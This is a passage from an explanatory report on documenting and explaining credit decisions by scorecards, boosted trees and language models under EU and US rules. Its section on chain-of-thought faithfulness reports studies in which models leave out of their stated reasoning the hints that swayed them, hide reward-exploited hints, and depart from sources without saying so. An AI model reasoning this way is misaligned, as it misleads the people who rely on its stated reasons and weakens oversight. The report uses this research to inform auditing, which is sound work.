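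They test the model directly by scoring many altered records. In one of their examples, about 20,000 scorings are enough to check whether a small change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test never gives false positives and finds over 90% of real effects, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs do. For a statement such as "if you had owed $3,000 or less", the lender only needs to score the changed record, as it did for the counterfactual in the previous section.

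*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions if they have one group of correlated features. It also proves that explanations that assign contributions to groups of features can succeed where single-feature explanations fail, which is another reason to group features into factors before writing a notice.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

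The EU AI Act doesn't name a preferred explanation method for European lenders to use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which one it favours by scoring ten methods against three sets of duties: the technical file in Article 11, the instructions and human oversight in Articles 13 and 14, and the explanation to the person affected in Article 86.

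They decided which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation must be faithful, stable and short. They then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. SHAP came first for all three sets of duties, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second for Article 86 with 0.68. LIME got the lowest possible rating for stability.

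These scores are a reasonable summary of what researchers think of the methods, but weak evidence about any particular lender's explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings from the literature and the researchers revised all of them, but they did not run the methods on a model. The rankings did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that check. SHAP got the maximum score for naming only features that influence the output, although one common version can credit a feature that the model never used. The FinRegLab results also show that SHAP can do well or badly depending on how a lender selects reasons from it. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance.

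### From the model to the letter

A lender can calculate the right reasons for a decision and still send the applicant the wrong ones. The FinRegLab researchers could not study how calculated reasons are turned into sentences for applicants, because the credit bureau had required them to hide the names of some features.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle a case that included allegations of discrimination (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement contains no admission, so what follows is the state's account.

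According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, employees who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the factors that Earnest's models used, including the applicant's type of degree, their school's rank and the average default rate of its former students. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another one.

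Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application without any insight into how it had reached that result.

One of the models had started as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Its reasons should have been easy to identify, but the menu of stated reasons could not express all of them. The letters therefore still need to be checked even when a model is readable.

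To check the reasons, the lender lists every feature the model uses, confirms that each one leads to a specific sentence, and repeats this whenever the model changes. If the system can't produce a reason, it should hold the letter until someone who can see the calculation finds one. Staff should also recalculate the reasons for a sample of past refusals and compare them with the letters applicants received.

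The settlement requires Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions, and to be able to validate each reason on every notice, not just a sample. Earnest must also keep records of its automated decisions for four years and maintain data on each application, including the inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used it. Another lender meeting the same standard with a black-box model would also have to keep the exact version of the model, the reference profile and the calculated contributions, because nobody could reproduce the reasons without them.

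## Writing the technical file for the supervisor

Earnest has to keep records that let somebody reconstruct a single decision. A supervisor usually also wants a technical file on the whole model, which documents its purpose, the data that went into it, how well it works and where it fails. The EU AI Act requires such a file for high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring. American banks rely on supervisory guidance about model risk management, meaning their procedures for approving, checking and monitoring models. That guidance has been much less specific about documents since April 2026.

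### What the AI Act requires

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to write the technical file. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is therefore both provider and deployer. It must finish the file before it first uses the model, keep it up to date and store it for ten years. The bank assesses its own compliance, so no outside body approves the file in advance, but its financial supervisor can demand it at any time.

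Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain. The design entry is the hardest to complete for a black-box model. The provider must describe the system's "general logic", its key design choices and the reasons for them, what it is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A lender could arguably satisfy the "general logic" requirement with a one-page description of how boosted trees work, but that page would fit any other boosted-tree model equally well. "Parameters" is ambiguous, because it could mean the features or the thousands of numbers that training produced. Only the first reading is useful to a supervisor, so a lender should report how much each group of features contributes across all applicants.

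Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks, and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider can comply without giving reasons for individual scores.

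These duties apply to lending from December 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the European Commission must design.

### What American guidance keeps and drops

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on which American banks had based their model procedures since 2011. The new guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

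SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation: banks assess conceptual soundness (whether the design and data suit the purpose), compare predictions with outcomes, and monitor the model while it is in use. It also keeps "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. Banks still maintain an inventory of their models.

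The looser parts of the new text matter more to whoever writes the file. SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions. The new section on documentation consists of two sentences on why adequate documentation helps. SR 11-7 also called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new text leaves the timing to the bank. Under the new text, validation is judged by its rigour rather than by the validators' position in the organisation.

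The definition of a model is narrower too. It covers "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments no longer falls under the guidance. A scorecard fitted by logistic regression is probably still covered, though a bank might argue that it isn't complex.

Banks that ignore SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

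Explainability has almost disappeared from the American documents. In its 2021 handbook on model risk, the OCC told banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew that handbook, along with a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. In SR 26-2, "interpretability measures" appear once, as a possible way to assess conceptual soundness when examining a model's theory is impractical.

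The guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many complex models may also need it. It covers ordinary boosted-tree credit models but not generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions itself. Smaller banks will probably face other expectations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, and in September their umbrella group published the questions and documents that examiners may use.

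An American bank could therefore lawfully keep a minimal technical file. That would be unwise, because the bank must still give accurate reasons for each refusal. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had also begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending and other high-risk areas, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

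Britain and Canada expect more. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, which took effect in May 2024, apply to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Under these principles, a model that is hard to explain counts as more complex, and more complex models are checked more closely. Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and expressly includes AI. Many summaries still describe the 2023 draft.

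### The file, item by item

One file can serve both sides of the Atlantic if the lender organises it around the longer European list:

| Item | EU AI Act | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Annex IV, point 1; Article 13 | Statement of purpose |
| Data and their origin | Annex IV, point 2(d) | Data selection, under conceptual soundness |
| Design choices | Annex IV, point 2(b) | Conceptual soundness |
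| Validation results | Annex IV, points 2(g) and 4 | Developmental testing and outcomes analysis |
| Known failures | Annex IV, point 3; Article 13 | Model limitations |
| Monitoring | Annex IV, point 9 | Ongoing monitoring |
| Logs | Articles 12 and 13 | No specific item |
| Who can override the model | Annex IV, points 2(e) and 3; Article 13 | No item on single decisions |

The file should state the model's purpose narrowly enough for somebody to notice when staff go beyond it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners suggests stating a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, but the advice suits any model. For example, "Supports credit decisions" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "Scores applications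 for unsecured personal loans of $1,000 to $20,000, and must not be used to set credit limits or to choose whom to chase for payment".

Annex IV requires the provider to document where the data came from, how it selected, labelled and cleaned them, and what their main characteristics are. This part of the file should also define default, because a model trained to predict payments 90 days late may rank people differently from one trained to predict payments 30 days late. It should describe the biggest gap in most lenders' records, which is that a lender knows whether the people it approved repaid but never learns whether those it refused would have. Because the test results therefore describe people like the lender's past borrowers, the file should give the number of applicants whom the old system would have refused and the new one would accept.

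Under design choices, the lender records which simpler models it tried and how much less accurate they were, which monotonic constraints it imposed, and which features it removed and why. It also records its method for calculating reasons, with the feature groups, the reference profile and the results of the tests in the previous section. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) advises lenders to validate an explanation technique in the context where they use it, so a supplier's general claims about its software are not enough.

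Annex IV requires all the test reports, dated and signed by whoever is responsible, so the lender can't include only the favourable ones. The file must also give the model's accuracy for specific groups of people. Before running a test, a validator should write down what result would count as a failure, because almost any number can look acceptable afterwards.

Known failures are easiest to manage as a running list, like a software bug list. Each entry needs the date the fault was found, the applicants it affects, what the lender did about it and whether it is still open.

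For monitoring, the lender names a measurement, a threshold, the person who acts when the measurement crosses it, and what that person does. Default rates are the obvious measurement but arrive late. In the meantime, the lender can watch things such as the share of applicants it refuses, the mix of ages and incomes among all applicants, and how often each reason appears in the letters. If "length of credit history" goes from 10% of letters to 25% in a month, either the applicants or the data feed has changed.

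The log should hold the data needed to reproduce a decision, the reasons the lender sent the applicant, and the name of anyone who changed the result. The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short to be much use in credit. Regulation B requires lenders to keep most consumer application records for 25 months. A lender that wants to check its decisions against repayment should keep the log until the loan ends.

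In the entry on overriding, the lender has to name the job that can reverse a single decision and the job that can switch off the whole model. It should also state what information these staff see, which procedure takes over when the model is off, and how often staff override the model. If nobody reverses any of 5,000 refusals, the model may be excellent, or the reviewers may be accepting its decisions without checking them. To find out, the lender can have a second officer review a sample of the refusals without seeing the model's score.

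### Writing down what nobody understands

A typical weak entry on limits might read:

> The model considers many factors and has performed well in extensive testing. Unusual cases are subject to appropriate human oversight.

The statement is true but too vague for any finding to disprove. A supervisor cannot tell from it which factors, tests or cases the writer had in mind.

Here is a stronger entry for an invented lender with a boosted-tree model, which refuses applicants whose chance of default is above 20%:

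> We tested the model on 40,000 loans made in 2024 that we had not used in training. It predicted that 5.8% of borrowers would default within a year, and 6.1% did. The AUC was 0.74 (test report 14, signed by the head of validation on 3 March 2026). Only 160 of these borrowers had a credit file less than a year old. The model predicted that 8% of them would default, and 19 people, or 12%, did. The true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 18%, so we make no claim about accuracy for this group. We have no test cases with utilisation above 110%. All the loans date from a period of low unemployment, and we don't know how the model would perform in a recession. For files between one and three years old, the predicted chance of default jumps from 16% to 22% when a rising balance takes utilisation past 62%. This decides some refusals. We retrained the model ten times with different random seeds,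 and the jump appeared in seven of the ten models, at points between 55% and 70% (test report 17). We don't know whether borrowers really behave this way or whether the training data contain a quirk. The software sends an application to a loan officer if the file is less than a year old, if utilisation is above 110%, or if the model would refuse someone with a file between one and three years old and utilisation between 55% and 70%. The officer sees our scorecard's result beside the model's and can approve or refuse the loan. If unemployment rises by two percentage points, the credit risk manager must switch all applications to the scorecard until we have tested the model again.

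A supervisor can check this entry's results by asking for test reports 14 and 17, and its safeguards by asking for the officers' decisions. The entry also separates two gaps in the lender's knowledge. The lender needs more data to judge new credit files, but it already has plenty of data around the jump at 62% and needs an investigation or a simpler model to find out why the jump is there.

The safeguards have drawbacks. The lender has only moved the uncertain cases to loan officers, who also make mistakes. When an officer refuses one of these applicants, the letter needs reasons from each stage that contributed. Some lenders' lawyers will worry that a written admission of ignorance could help someone who sues. It could, but a lender that knew about the jump and left it out would be in a worse position if its test reports came to light.

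A lender can also honestly write "we don't know" only after a reasonable search. That rules out questions it could have tested in an afternoon but didn't, such as the effect of a small change in utilisation.

### When the supplier will not share details

A bank that buys a finished credit model and uses it unchanged under the supplier's name is only a deployer under the AI Act. The supplier writes the Annex IV file and gives it to the authorities on request, while the bank receives the instructions under Article 13. If the bank puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or turns a general tool into a credit scorer, it becomes the provider and has to produce the file.

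The European Union's 2026 amendments strengthened the bank's position. The original provider must give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and allow targeted technical access for testing. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a bank should look for that clause before it signs. A bank that builds a credit model around a bought component must have a written agreement with the component's supplier on the information and access it will get. Free, open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models.

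American guidance gives banks no such claim on suppliers. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found opposite approaches in other countries. Japan's principles accept that banks may have to validate a model on the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat any supplier's model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

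Where the law allows it, a bank can learn a lot about a supplier's model without seeing inside it. It can ask the supplier to score several thousand of the bank's past applicants and compare the scores with what those people repaid. It can build a readable model on the same cases and study the applicants whose scores differ most between the two models. It can submit altered records, raising utilisation or adding a late payment, and see how the score changes. It can also send the same 1,000 records every month, and if the scores change, the supplier has changed the model.

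A good contract would require the supplier to announce such changes in advance. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends terms on this and on audit rights, notice of incidents and liability for harm. The bank should record the supplier's refusals, with dates, in its own file. A supervisor who reads "We asked for the training data on 4 May and the supplier declined, so we do not know whether it includes people with credit files under a year old" can see where the bank should concentrate its own testing.

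Outside testing is not enough for an American lender, which has to name the factors that the model actually scored. Regulation B does not accept failing to reach a qualifying score as a reason. If the supplier won't reveal the features, or at least give accurate reasons for each score, the lender should not use the model to refuse anyone.

### Accepting less explainability in return for safeguards

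Few supervisors' rules on models mention explainability by name. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that the rules still require it implicitly, because banks can't comply without it. Directors need to understand a model to challenge it, developers to document its logic, validators to judge whether its design is sound, and business staff to question results that look wrong.

Complex models do badly on each point. Nobody can conclusively trace a deep neural network's result to particular inputs. Some rules require a fresh approval whenever a bank changes a model, but it's unclear what counts as a change when a system updates itself with new data. Suppliers may refuse to tell independent validators how their models work. The rules also require closer checking of riskier models, and an opaque model in an important use will usually count as risky, so, as the paper notes, the rules require the most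 explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

SR 26-2 came out seven months after this analysis and eases one of these problems, since an American bank may now use comparisons with other models as evidence that its model is sound.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting banks use models that fall short of the normal standard of explanation, provided the shortfall is limited and the models perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Banks would also have to add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, better control of data and human oversight. The proposal also suggests circuit breakers, which halt a model automatically in extreme conditions, and calls for banks to be ready to withdraw a model quickly once they find a serious flaw.

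The paper suggests allowing models that calculate a bank's minimum capital only for certain kinds of loan, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital. Suppose a bank's only assets are €1 billion of personal loans. Under the standard rules, the loans count as €750 million after weighting for risk, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of that, or €60 million. If its own model puts the weighted figure at €450 million, the bank would need €36 million without a floor. Basel III's floor, 72.5% of the standard figure, raises this to €43.5 million. A 90% floor for models that are hard to explain would raise it to €54 million. The model would still reduce the requirement by €6 million, and a serious error in it could do less damage.

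One criticism, suggested by Rudin's work, is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often imaginary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a report from Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute which notes that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. In the loan data that Schwartz and colleagues used, the additive model did slightly better than the boosted trees. A black box could therefore look "significantly better" than a plain logistic regression but no better than a good additive model, so supervisors should insist on a comparison with both. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would ask developers to justify a complex model against simpler ones in various scenarios, which is close to Rudin's milder proposal.

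Such critics could also object that several of the safeguards depend on the missing understanding. A loan officer can't usefully overrule a score without knowing what it is based on. Circuit breakers work better for card fraud, where losses show up within days, than for loans that take two years to default.

A bank could argue that the floor penalises accurate models. If the model measures risk better, the extra €10.5 million in the example protects nobody and could have supported new loans. The paper partly agrees, warning that a ban would remove the incentive to develop better models. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes the American change in similar terms, arguing that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models. Engineers who prefer testing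 to explanation would go further, though tests on past loans are least reliable in a recession, when a bank most needs its capital.

Neither a capital floor nor a waiver does much for an applicant who is refused. Extra capital protects depositors if the model is wrong about thousands of borrowers, but it doesn't correct one applicant's record. Bank supervisors can't waive the ECOA or GDPR duties to give reasons, so a bank allowed to use a less explainable model would still have to find accurate reasons for each refusal.

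## Explaining decisions that involve a language model

Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's whole file, including the application form, three months of bank statements and a letter from her main client, and asks it to approve or refuse the loan. The methods that produce reasons for the decisions of a scorecard or boosted trees fail at almost every step.

### Why the usual procedure breaks down

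Those methods start from a list of factors, each with one value for the applicant and another for the reference profile. Free text has no such list. The lender could treat each sentence as a factor, but removing one changes how the others read. For example, "This was a one-off" makes no sense without the sentence about the missed payment. Approved applicants' files also have no matching sentence to replace the one removed.

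The same file can also get different answers, because a language model's output is partly random. Most suppliers let customers reduce this randomness to make the answers more repeatable, though a reordered paragraph may still reverse a borderline decision. If the output is still random, the lender has to run the model many times to estimate how often it would refuse the applicant. Baseline Shapley with six factors needs 64 scorings, so at 20 runs each, one applicant would take 1,280 runs.

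Most lenders also rent the model from a supplier, who can change or withdraw it. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in its November framework that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if updates change its behaviour. A lender that has to justify a refusal two years later may find that the model it used no longer exists.

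When asked why it refused an applicant, a language model will produce a fluent answer, such as "the applicant's income is irregular". It generates this answer as it does any other text, by choosing likely continuations, so the answer may be a plausible reason for refusing somebody with that file and still have nothing to do with why the model refused this applicant.

### Whether the reasoning text reveals the real reason

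Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It could be better evidence of how the model reached the answer than a reason written afterwards, because the text is part of the model's input when it produces the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known of these tests in 2025. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest. Models rewarded in training for exploiting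 hints used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest (35.5%) for those that nudged a model to stay consistent with an earlier answer. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

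A refused applicant normally sees only what the lender takes from the model's final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

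A lender that copied its reasons from the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint in 819 cases, and none of those answers mentioned it. These shares are approximate because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "pattern", which can miss a paraphrase or count an unrelated use of the word. A lender still has good reason to keep the model's reasoning as well as its answer, but some suppliers give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

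In a loan file, unlike an exam question, the important information is often in attached documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of situation on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked the models for a view on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's own leanings. This information was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had fetched. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

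Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's leaning, depending on the condition. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, and combined the two rates:

Unstated influence = F × (1 − C)

F is the share of all answers that follow the leaning, and C is the share of those answers whose reasoning explicitly includes the decision to do so. If F is 0.5 and C is 0.6, the unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

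For all 15 models, C was lower when the information came from a fetched document rather than the user's message, and lower when the model had to infer the leaning. The gap between message and document ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unstated influence by at most 0.07. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed that gap on seven models, in some cases only because unstated influence rose for information in the message. Other AI models judged the answers and the reasoning. The absolute rates depended on the judge, but the pattern was the same with both judges.

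A bank statement that software fetches and a model has to interpret matches the least favourable combination in this experiment. But the models were adapting opinions to a reader, not deciding on a loan, so a lender's rates may differ.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because it can leave out one influence and still contain steps that helped produce the answer. This objection is fair if the question is whether the reasoning contributed to the answer. It is less helpful to an American lender, because Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, so a true but incomplete account can break the rule.

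*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers which depended more on steps outside the relevant reasoning also tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across datasets and models. It found no consistent link between this kind of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. This suggests that a lender should be most suspicious of the stated reasons when repeated runs disagree, and should not treat a good accuracy record as evidence that the reasons are true.

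### Extracting facts for a readable model

The easiest design to explain uses the language model only for reading. The language model fills in fixed fields, such as monthly income, number of returned payments and length of the current contract, and a readable model scores them. The lender can then calculate the reasons for a refusal exactly, as with any scorecard. Young describes a related technique in which a model translates a question into a small program, which a computer then runs. People can inspect the calculation, although the translation may be wrong.

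Suppliers offer tools that suit this design. OpenAI's *Decisions* describes a service that checks conditions, selects from fixed options and scores text and images against a rubric. Fixed options prevent a model from inventing a category, but not from choosing the wrong one. For each field, the lender can require the model to quote the passage it used, and ordinary software can check that the passage is in the document. Staff can then check a random sample by hand for errors that this check misses, such as mistaking income before tax for income after tax.

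The lender should limit the fields to facts that a clerk could verify. A field such as "strength of business plan, 1 to 5" brings the problem back, because the scorecard would show that the lender refused the loan because of a 2, but nobody could show why the plan got a 2.

Extraction also fails if the model substitutes its own assessment for what a document contains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested three models on sources whose content conflicted with the models' own views. Of the reasoning texts from a Claude model, 65.1% contained an argument that the source was misinformation, after which the output departed from the source. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning usually covered the document's structure and never mentioned the change. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%. Payslips are less contentious than the material that caused the most problems in that study,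 but a letter from an employer in a controversial industry might not be.

The main drawback of this design is that it loses information. An applicant's explanation of why she missed a payment may be good evidence that she will repay, but the scorecard can't use it unless a field exists for it. The lender can measure the loss by comparing the scorecard's accuracy with and without the extracted fields, and against that of a language model that reads the whole file.

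### Drafting for a person who decides

The language model can also summarise the file or recommend a decision while a loan officer decides. The reasons in the letter are then the officer's own, provided she forms them herself. If she reads only a summary, she doesn't see what the model left out, so the model still influences the decision by selecting the facts. She needs the original documents and enough time to read them, which at 15 minutes a file is 2,500 hours for 10,000 applications.

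A lender can measure how much the draft influences its officers by having some of them decide a random sample of files before they see the model's recommendation. If officers agree with the model in 98% of cases when they see the draft first and in 80% when they don't, the draft is changing decisions, and the officers' stated reasons are weak evidence of why the lender refused an application.

Banks also tend to start using these tools for more important purposes over time. Mayer Brown reports that, under the OCC's framework, a tool that a bank approved for internal research may need further review before it affects decisions. It also reports that examiners may treat use outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable.

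A more cautious version keeps the language model out of the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the international insurance supervisors suggesting that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. A lender could likewise base its decisions on its scorecard and send a file to an officer whenever the language model's assessment differs.

### Letting the model decide

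If the language model makes the decision itself, the lender needs a log from which somebody else could repeat the run. The log should hold:

- the full input, including the lender's standing instructions and every document the system fetched
- the supplier's exact version name, the date and time, and the settings for randomness
- the complete output, with the reasoning text if the supplier provides it
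- any calls the model made to other software, and what came back

The OCC's framework also covers records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review. Lenders may overlook that such a log creates a second copy of the applicant's bank statements, which they have to protect and eventually delete.

The log records what happened but not why. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how completely organisations can fill in a standard decision record for four kinds of system. They can complete it fully for fixed rules, partially for a mixture of rules and machine learning, and only minimally for ordinary machine learning. For AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, the record breaks down because the decision spreads over many steps, the evidence ends up in different places and it becomes unclear who is responsible.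 The comparison is theoretical, not experimental, but it matches the order of difficulty here. A scorecard fed by extracted facts mixes rules and machine learning, so its decisions can be partially recorded. An agent that gathers documents, weighs them and refuses the loan is the hardest case.

The lender can repeat the run later only while the supplier still offers the same version. It should therefore test the reasons for a refusal on the day it decides, and keep the results.

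### Running one application 20 times

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for testing explanations, which a lender can adapt. The researchers sample 30 responses to a prompt, edit one thing in the prompt, and sample again to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a small program would return. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses made the error. They concluded that the names had caused it.

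Here is the method on an invented application. A freelance translator asks for a $5,000 loan, and the language model refuses. In its reasoning it cites irregular income. The lender runs the same file 20 times, then makes one change at a time and runs each version 20 times:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 14 |
| Same facts, paragraphs in a different order | 13 |
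| Same yearly income, in equal monthly amounts | 13 |
| Three-year contract with her main client instead of one year | 11 |
| Different name | 15 |
| Returned rent payment in March removed, later balances corrected | 2 |

The model's decision varied even when the file didn't change. It approved the same file in 6 of 20 runs, so the applicant had roughly a 30% chance of getting the loan, and no fact about her explains which result she got. With so few runs, the true chance of approval could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

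The decision depends on the returned payment. If the payment made no difference, a gap as large as 14 refusals against 2 would arise by chance about once in 4,000 attempts. Evening out her income made almost no difference, although 11 of the 14 refusals cited irregular income. If the lender had copied the model's reason into the letter, she would have tried to fix the wrong thing, and if the returned payment belonged to someone else, she might never have noticed.

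Smaller differences, such as three fewer refusals with a longer contract, could easily be chance. Even a fall from 14 refusals to 8 would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the lender needs more runs to confirm or dismiss an effect of that size. Finding only one extra refusal under another name doesn't rule out an effect of names either. A test for discrimination needs hundreds or thousands of files, because a small effect on each applicant can add up to a large difference between groups.

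Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by 15 points or less. By this standard, removing the returned payment changed the behaviour (60 points) and the new income pattern did not (5 points). The researchers also warn that some behaviour shifts with trivial changes in wording for no apparent reason, so the table includes a version with only the order changed.

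The lender could put this in the file:

> On 9 March 2027 we ran this application 20 times with the same model version and settings. The model refused it 14 times and approved it six times. We allow an automatic decision only if at most one run in 20 differs from the rest, so a loan officer decided without seeing the model's answers. When we removed the returned rent payment of 3 March and corrected the later balances, the model refused the application in two of 20 runs. No other change we tested changed the number of refusals by more than three. In 11 of the 14 original refusals, the model's output gave irregular income as a reason, but the test did not support that reason. The officer refused the loan because of the returned payment and the size of the loan relative to income, and our letter gives those reasons.

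Even if all 20 runs had ended in refusal, the model might still approve the same file up to 14% of the time. The lender could instead run the model 21 times on each file and take the majority decision. If the model refuses a file 70% of the time, the majority would approve it less than 3% of the time. This makes the result more consistent, at 21 times the running cost, but the lender still has to find the reasons for it.

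A file also contains far more facts than anyone can vary, and changing them one at a time can miss two facts that affect the decision only in combination.

Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation of 5 to 15 edits, including the cost of the AI agent that chose them. At that price, investigating 500 refusals would cost $500 to $1,000, though loan files with months of bank statements would cost more than the prompts in the study. The agent's written explanations were often convincing, but the researchers expected many to be partly wrong, so they treated only the measured results as true, and a lender should too.

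### What suppliers document under the EU code

The EU AI Act puts separate duties on the companies that supply general-purpose models, the large models that other firms build into their products. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to meet them. Its transparency chapter has a form where suppliers record the model's name and version, release date, size, input and output formats, licence, intended uses, training process, training data, computing power and energy use.

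The form indicates who may see each entry. Firms that build a system on the model receive the information they need, such as the intended uses, the acceptable-use policy, the technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The design choices in the training process go only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. A supplier that signs the code also agrees to answer a firm's further questions, normally within 14 days, if the firm needs the answer to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act.

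A lender that builds its own credit system on a general-purpose model can use this information in its technical file. The acceptable-use policy may determine the system's design, because some suppliers forbid automated credit decisions without human review. The lender can also use its right to ask questions, for example about how accurately the model reads scanned documents in Hungarian.

None of this explains a refusal, because the form describes the model in general and has no entry on why a particular file produced a particular answer. The code requires suppliers to keep old documentation for ten years but does not require them to keep old versions of the model running, so a lender that wants to repeat a decision has to secure access by contract to the version it used.

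The code also leaves gaps in who gets the information. A lender that buys a finished credit tool depends on the seller to pass on what is in the model supplier's documents. When the code came out, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, although the Act's duties still apply to both. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. A lender using an exempt model gets less documentation but can keep a copy of the model and run the same version for as long as it likes.

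### What American banks do without binding guidance

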